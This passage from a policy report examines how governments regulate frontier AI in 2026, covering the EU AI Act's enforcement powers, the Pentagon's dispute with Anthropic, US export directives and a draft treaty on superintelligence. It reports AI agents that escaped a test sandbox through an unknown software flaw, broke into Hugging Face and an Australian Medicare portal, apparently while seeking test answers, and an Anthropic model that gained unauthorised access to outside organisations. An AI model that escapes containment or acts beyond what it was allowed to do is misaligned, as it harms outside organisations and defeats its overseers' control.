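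Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The leading states could easily keep such a ban because they have already renounced biological weapons and fear that terrorists will acquire them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call this a shallow agreement, and compliance with it would not show that those states were willing to limit their own frontier models.

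The exchange of testing methods may matter more for later enforcement than the hotline, because inspectors cannot check whether a model has crossed a limit until both governments agree on how to measure its capabilities. Amodei also asked the Council for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident. American and Chinese officials could work on shared tests and definitions without giving up compute or admitting inspectors. If they cannot agree on those, they are unlikely to agree on limits that would require far greater concessions.

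## Foreign regulators and American AI companies

A government that cannot bind the United States can still make rules for American companies that sell to its citizens. It does not need Washington's consent, because each company must either follow the rules or lose those customers. In mid-2026, several break-ins by American AI agents gave other governments a reason to use this power.

### Break-ins by AI agents

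In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards turned off and no direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install programs, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

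Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it said that it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack's effects. On 19 July OpenAI discovered what its models had done inside its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own models had carried out the attack. It said so publicly on 21 July.

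Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Hugging Face is an American company, although its founders are French and it has an office in Paris. Australia had a clearer cross-border case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June and that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

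Australia could make some demands of American AI companies under its general laws. Its Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business in the country, and the privacy commissioner can order them to produce documents. Courts can impose penalties of A$50 million or more for serious breaches of the Act. But the duty to report a data breach falls on the organisation that holds the data, which can report only what it knows about. The main criminal offence of unauthorised access requires intent, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove if an AI agent had done something its developer never asked for.

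Australia had no AI law that let it inspect OpenAI's models or make the company change how it tested them. In December 2025 its government had set aside plans for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI. The United States also had no treaty duty to warn Australia, because AI has no equivalent of the notification convention that followed Chernobyl. By November 2026 the Australian government was preparing stricter rules.

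### What the EU's AI Act lets the Commission do

The European Union has a stronger position because it has about 450 million people and a law written for general-purpose models. Any company that places such a model on the EU market must follow the AI Act, wherever it is based. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel companies to cooperate. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's notice of the change, lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks developers must address.

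The Commission will normally begin by asking for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require a company's technical documents and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. It must give its reasons and a deadline. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole. Few proposals for international verification of AI go as far as these evaluations can. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Office demand access to source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that run it. Inspectors may ask for all the access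 that the company's own employees have, and may tell the company to switch off logs that would record what they look at.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers its own remedies, the Commission can make them binding. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

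A company that ignores one of these demands, which the Act calls "requests", risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

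A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, because 3 per cent of its turnover is more than €15 million. It would take in that much in about eleven days. At a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent would be only €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

Exclusion from the market could cost the larger company much more than a fine. If it made a quarter of its sales in the EU and earned €4 billion a year in profit from them, losing the European market for one year would cost it more than three times the largest possible fine. The power to restrict a model accounts for most of the cost of exclusion (X) in the inequality.

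The Commission may find these powers harder to use than the Act's text suggests. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. Models that companies placed on the market before August 2025 need not comply until August 2027. The Act also exempts purely military and national security systems.

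### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the break-ins. Constantin reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests under the new powers had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On the same day, the Commission's scientific panel of 60 outside experts held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

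On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore used only the first of its powers, requesting information, by early December. It had also asked whether the break-ins affected any organisation based in the EU.

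Once proceedings open, a decision could still take years. Under another EU law, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. AI companies replace their best models several times in that time.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. Legislators wanted to protect scientific research and early product development. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both companies' models escaped during tests. OpenAI can also argue that its prototype was never going to reach the market.

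The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, although the Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the models attacked a working company.

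The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development" of those models as well as their sale and use. This duty would mean little for development if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission may also find it easier to apply the law to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the prototype. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe when the test took place, the company was not testing it "prior to" release.

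OpenAI might also have a defence based on timing. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026, after the July break-in. To avoid punishing OpenAI retroactively, the Commission might have to show that the underlying failures continued into August.

A frontier model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, as OpenAI's prototype did. If the courts read the exemption broadly, a developer could keep its most dangerous model in the laboratory for years without coming under the Act. If they accept the Commission's reading, a developer that sells any advanced model in Europe might have to answer for how it tests the next one in California. Even a company that relies on the exemption would be unwise to ignore the Commission's requests for information, because the Commission can fine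 it separately for false or incomplete answers.

### American pressure on European digital rules

The Trump administration considers many European digital laws unfair to American companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules burdened American firms. In April American diplomats wrote to the European Commission to oppose its planned code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the Commission published the code in July. In August Trump threatened countries that kept such rules with further tariffs and limits on chip exports. In December his trade representative named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

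A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, who as a commissioner had overseen both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on harmful online content. The department accused the five of pressing American platforms to censor speech, so its complaint was about the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act.

The Commission kept acting against American companies after each round of pressure.

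| American step | What the Commission did next |
|---|---|
| February 2025: memorandum threatening tariffs | April 2025: fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million |
| August 2025: threat of tariffs and chip export limits | September 2025: fined Google €2.95 billion |
| November 2025: offer to ease steel tariffs if the EU softened its digital rules | December 2025: fined X €120 million |
| December 2025: visa bans | January 2026: opened an investigation of Grok, X's chatbot |

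Still, the pressure had some effect. In September 2025 the Commission held back the Google fine for several days after its trade commissioner objected, reportedly out of concern for a pending cut in American car tariffs. The EU had also promised, in a joint statement on trade that August, not to adopt network usage fees, which would have made large American platforms pay European telecommunications companies for the traffic the platforms generate. No such fees were in place, so the promise did not require the EU to change existing law.

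The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months, are harder to explain. Europeans had their own reasons for the delay, although it could easily look like a concession to the United States, which had been criticising the Act for more than a year. The standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and several member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had blamed regulation for part of Europe's weak growth, also asked for a delay.

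The EU's choice of which rules to postpone also suggests that these reasons mattered more than American pressure. It delayed the high-risk duties, which fall on thousands of companies, many of them European. If it had mainly been trying to satisfy Washington, it would have delayed the duties on general-purpose models, which affect American developers most. American diplomats had singled out the code that explains those duties. Yet they began on the date set in 2024, as did the powers to enforce them. The amendments also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems built into the largest online platforms, most of which are American.

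The same caution applies to a proposed law on who pays for harm caused by AI. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying that no agreement was likely. Member states had been divided over it for years. The withdrawal looked like a surrender because the Commission announced it on the day Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris.

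The public record therefore shows that American pressure briefly delayed one fine and closed off one possible charge, but not that it changed the AI Act. The pressure may also have led officials to choose smaller fines or not to open a case, and nobody outside the Commission would know. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test of this pressure, because they concern a technology the United States considers strategic.

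Canada gave way much faster. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025 over Canada's digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU sends about a fifth of its external exports there. The same penalties can be unbearable for one trading partner and only painful for another, as South Korea and India found with their nuclear programmes.

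### What access to the European market can achieve

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt European rules worldwide. Companies do this when leaving the European market would lose them too much revenue and making one product is cheaper than making several. Apple, for example, replaced the iPhone's charging port worldwide in 2023 because the EU was about to require a common one.

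A foreign regulator has already used market access to change an American AI product. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for Europeans to keep their data out of training. During those weeks it also gave users everywhere a way to turn off their chat history. The authority won these changes without help from the American government, but they cost OpenAI little and did not limit what it could build.

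Some of the AI Act's requirements should spread in the same way. A developer usually trains one large model for all its customers, so if European rules lead it to test that model for dangerous abilities, people in other countries benefit too. But the developer can vary the finished product by country much more easily. In 2024 Meta withheld from European users the versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, but continued to develop and release them elsewhere. Apple has kept Siri AI, its new assistant, out of the EU and blames European competition law. Virkkunen replied that nothing in the law prevented its release and called the absence "their own decision", according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

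The value of the European market therefore limits what the EU can demand. The hypothetical company above earns €4 billion a year there, so it would accept extra testing at a cost of €200 million, even if it had to do the testing for every customer. But if the EU asked it to stop training more capable models for a year, and it expected to lose €15 billion by falling behind its rivals, it would do better to leave Europe and keep training. If the United States government also values the lead from that training, it has a reason beyond the company's profits to help the company resist, or to threaten Europe on its behalf.

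A smaller market gives a government less to bargain with. Australia has about 27 million people. In February 2021 Facebook (now Meta) blocked news there over a law that would have made it pay publishers. The government amended the law within a week, and Facebook restored the news. If Australia alone required OpenAI to open its laboratories to inspectors after the Medicare breach, OpenAI could likewise threaten to leave. A joint demand from Australia, the EU and other large markets would be harder to refuse.

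Withdrawal would also hurt the governments that provoked it. European companies would have to rely on weaker models while their competitors could still use the American ones. The harm would depend on how good the substitutes are. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the data contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Europe could presumably replace American models for many tasks, but it would still depend on foreign technology.

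The Commission has at least five years to fine a company for what it did in Europe, even if the company has since left. Collecting the money might be difficult, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines, so the Commission would depend on the assets the company still had in Europe. Once the company stopped selling in Europe, the AI Act would no longer apply to its new models, but an agent that escaped from its laboratory could still reach European computers.

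## Washington's power over American AI companies

The US government can cancel an American AI company's contracts, restrict its business partners and forbid it to serve foreigners. That is much more power than the European Commission has, since the Commission can threaten the company with the loss of one market. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, and later made the company withdraw two models that people were using around the world. Neither step was sovereign override in the strict sense, because neither defied an outside rule, but both affect how far other states can rely on American AI and on American companies' promises about it.

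### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

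In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. If he is right about surveillance, a promise to use Claude lawfully would give Americans little protection from it.

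Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

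Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Under Hegseth's ban, a firm that made army boots would have had to stop using Claude for its payroll. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

Anthropic kept its limits even though it had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and it claims that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But its refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon, which reached a deal with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. A developer's own limits constrain a government only while no rival offers a comparable model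 on terms the government prefers.

### Two courts, two definitions of risk

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. It won one case and lost the other, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation on 27 August. The law behind it covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government relied on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to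 a contract. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It applied a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinions. The majority held that the supplier's motives do not matter. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote "kill switch", but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions for ever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and deceit. She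 warned that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

The majority's reading is hard to limit to Anthropic. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could be said to manipulate its product in this sense. But the judges had reason to be cautious, because the United States was at war. When the same court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

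On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

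Until then, the second designation stands. Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon, and contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work, though they may use it elsewhere. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government has meanwhile been seeking ways to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats. News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

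### The directive of 12 June 2026

While both cases were before the courts, the Commerce Department used export controls against the same company. On the evening of 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as a licence requirement, under which Anthropic needed permission to provide either model to any foreign person. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

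Export law can apply inside an office in San Francisco because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. It is less clear that the law covers people who use a model over the internet, because they send questions and receive answers but never obtain the model's parameters. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power online was not in itself an export. Khodjaev notes that the question remains unresolved. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but complied.

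Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. If, for illustration, 4 million of its users were foreigners and a quick check caught 99 per cent of them, 40,000 would still have had access. Civil penalties under export law can exceed $300,000 per violation, even for honest mistakes, so the company could in theory have owed $12 billion.

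The Commerce Department did not give its reasons in the directive. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. After watching a demonstration, it judged that the flaws were minor and that people could find them with other public models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports of a different concern, that Anthropic's most advanced model could find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A company can repair a faulty safeguard quickly, but it can't easily remove an ability that also makes the model useful to defenders. Customers who did not know which problem worried the government could not judge how long they would lose access.

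The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### GPT-5.6 and Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary system of early government access to frontier models. Developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and may choose those partners jointly with the government. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

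Officials had until 1 August to design the system, but were already supervising a release in June. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 while agencies tested it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned him not to proceed without other agencies' agreement. From 26 June only about twenty organisations could use the model, and OpenAI had given their names to the government. According to an internal memo, officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had finished its review. A White House spokesperson then said that the government had not given approval and that companies did not need it.

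The spokesperson was right about the law, since OpenAI had cooperated voluntarily. But the request came two weeks after the same government had forced a rival to withdraw its best models, and OpenAI could hardly ignore that. Khodjaev calls the result close to advance approval in effect. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also treats it as licensing in practice. The administration has since withheld the details of the system, as The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

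Supervising releases also leaves a gap in safety. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began during an OpenAI test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the break-in on poor containment, and argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of a model's release and too little to how companies run it.

### The White House accord

The government has also used its influence to ask the companies for internal checks. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, *White House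 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports.

In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if it gave the auditor nothing to examine for a year.

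Even so, companies may take the accord seriously because of what the government could do to them. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thorough audit costs a company 5, and that the company sees a 10 per cent chance that refusing it would lead to a shutdown like the one in June, which would cost 100. Refusing then has an expected cost of 10, twice that of the audit, so the company has reason to cooperate even though no law requires it to.

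This kind of pressure lasts only while officials want the audits, because an administration that lost interest could stop asking without repealing anything. An administration could also use the same pressure to get a company to remove a safeguard, as the Pentagon tried to do in February.

### States that depend on American models

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that their contracts gave them no remedy. Khodjaev distinguishes the people the directive targeted from those it affected indirectly. A foreign engineer lost access because of nationality, while a foreign bank, which is not a national of any country, lost access only because Anthropic had to shut off everyone. The US government did not need to decide anything about either customer's country, so an alliance with Washington did not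 protect them.

Few states have enough compute to replace what they might lose. Khodjaev cites a Federal Reserve comparison in which the United States has about 74 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity and the European Union has under 5 per cent. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier models.

The Federal Reserve's shares are uncertain because its dataset omits most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Even if the dataset covers 20 per cent, the top of the estimated range, the American machines in it make up only about 15 per cent of world capacity (0.74 × 0.2). The published shares hold for the whole world only if the missing machines are spread among countries in roughly the same way. The dataset's compilers say that a country's share could be wrong by several percentage points. An error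 of that size would leave the American lead over the EU intact, since the EU's share could double and still be less than a seventh of America's.

Having data centres at home would not have protected a state from the directive in June, because it applied wherever the computers were. A German company using Claude from a data centre in Frankfurt would also have lost access.

The United States could use this dependence to pressure other governments. It might threaten to withdraw models from a country whose AI rules it disliked, much as Trump threatened in 2025 to limit chip exports over digital regulation. Nothing suggests that the June directive had this purpose. Such a threat would cost American developers revenue and send their customers to rivals, so it would be more believable against a small market than against the whole EU.

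### National models, open weights and several suppliers

A state with its own frontier model would escape this pressure, but very few could afford to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. An annual budget that pays for training one frontier model today would, three years later, pay for an eighth of one at the lower growth rate and about one forty-third at the higher. They therefore advise most states to concentrate on running finished models themselves, and on controlling the data and the conditions of use.

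Once a state has downloaded an open-weight model, no foreign government can switch off the copy. Running the model locally also keeps sensitive information in the country. A bank that sends customer data to a foreign AI service loses some control over that data every day, even if the service is never interrupted.

For many purposes, a model some months behind the frontier is good enough. It may not be for cyber defence, because attackers may have a better one. British and American testers gave Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ten attempts at a simulated network attack, and it completed all 32 steps once. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

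The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a state that adopts them may exchange dependence on American developers for dependence on Chinese ones. Khodjaev warns that users have no independent way to find out what a developer trained a model to favour. He considers this dependence deeper in one respect than the risk of losing access, because no loss of service reveals it. Using a Chinese model may also add to the legal risks of a bank already worried about American sanctions. Running a large model takes a lot of chips, many of which are subject to American export controls.

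Buying from several suppliers helps only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a crisis there is a 10 per cent chance that Washington cuts off all American models, and a separate 5 per cent chance that each service fails for its own reasons.

| What the customer uses | Chance of having no model |
|---|---|
| One American model | 14.5% |
| Two American models | 10.2% |
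| One American model and one open-weight model on its own computers | 0.7% |

A second American supplier removes most of a customer's ordinary risk but almost none of the political risk. An open-weight model makes a larger difference, even if it is weaker than the second supplier's model, provided the customer has the chips to run it and has practised switching to it.

Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access and pool computing power with their neighbours. A guarantee could not stop the United States from putting its own security first, for the same reasons that treaties often cannot. But it could require some notice before access ends, and even two weeks would give a hospital or a power company time to move to another model.

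### Elected governments and unwritten rules

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth relied on this when he said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, rather than "unelected tech executives". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agrees with Judge Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a company it relies on reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

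This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do, but it does not justify letting the Pentagon cut the company off from other customers. Congress is elected too, and it can change surveillance law if the law has not kept up with AI. A contract negotiation between a cabinet secretary and a company is a poor way to make that decision, whichever side wins.

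The democratic argument is weaker still when Washington cuts off people abroad, who have no vote in American elections. Khodjaev objects that the government wrote down no criteria, procedure, time limit or means of appeal for its interventions in June. He contrasts this with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. Portugal and Austria disliked being in the middle tier, but because the rule was published, they knew their status and could argue about it.

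Officials may reasonably want to act on a dangerous flaw without waiting for a formal rule, and to withhold tests that could help attackers, but neither requires unlimited discretion. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission temporarily keep a model off the market in an emergency, and sets conditions for doing so. The United States could likewise let officials issue an order at once, but require them to give the company their reasons within days. The order would lapse unless they renewed it. Officials could keep technical details secret and still let a judge review the evidence.

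Such a law would be compatible with Anthropic's position that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process, set out in statute and based on technical facts. It would also help allies estimate how likely they were to lose access and how much to spend on substitutes. For now, their safest assumption is that they could lose access again at any time, which gives them a reason to invest in alternatives that the United States does not control.

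## Proposed AI treaties and the state that refuses or leaves

Governments have so far discussed testing AI models and warning each other about accidents. Some researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further and stop anyone from building more capable models until it is safe. Such a treaty would give the leading AI states a strong motive for sovereign override, because they would have to give up the part of AI they value most.

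Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has 15 articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They want to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

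### What the draft would limit

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek's V3, which used about three times the limit in 2024. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training.

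Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. With 16 H100s, a developer could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, and monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

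Members could keep running existing models and would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty. This refusal would seriously hurt a country that cannot make its own chips (X), but it is a weaker threat against China and weaker still against the United States.

### Checking how chips are used

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

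At a declared site, inspectors would need to distinguish training models from running finished ones. Chips exchange data much faster during training, so slow connections between them would let a site run models but not train large ones. Inspectors could also measure the site's power, heat and network traffic. They could require the operator to declare what the chips had been doing, then repeat some of that work to check that the results matched. If inspectors still could not tell whether the chips were being used for training, the operator would have to switch them off.

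Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that arms control is ready for AI. They note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured the neutrons from a missile's warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can detect a dangerous AI model before it does harm. This is a serious objection to any treaty that limits what models can do, but less so to a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

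Speed is a bigger difficulty. A data centre the size of Huawei's at Horinger, running at 40 per cent of its full speed, could finish a run of 10^24 operations in under nine hours. Inspectors who visited once a month would discover the run far too late, so the draft requires continuous on-site monitoring.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The host country would have to give access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would first have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft borrows the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues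 rely instead on each power's own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum in other member states.

A government that distrusts its rivals might also resist because it would see the register of chip sites as a list of targets, much as Iran fears that inspectors will help its enemies target its nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues themselves count it as an advantage that chips in a few declared places are easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty.

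### Protective actions and Article XV

Article XII of the draft lets a member act on its own if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is pursuing superintelligence. These "protective actions" could include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. It would not have to prove the other state's intent, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence.

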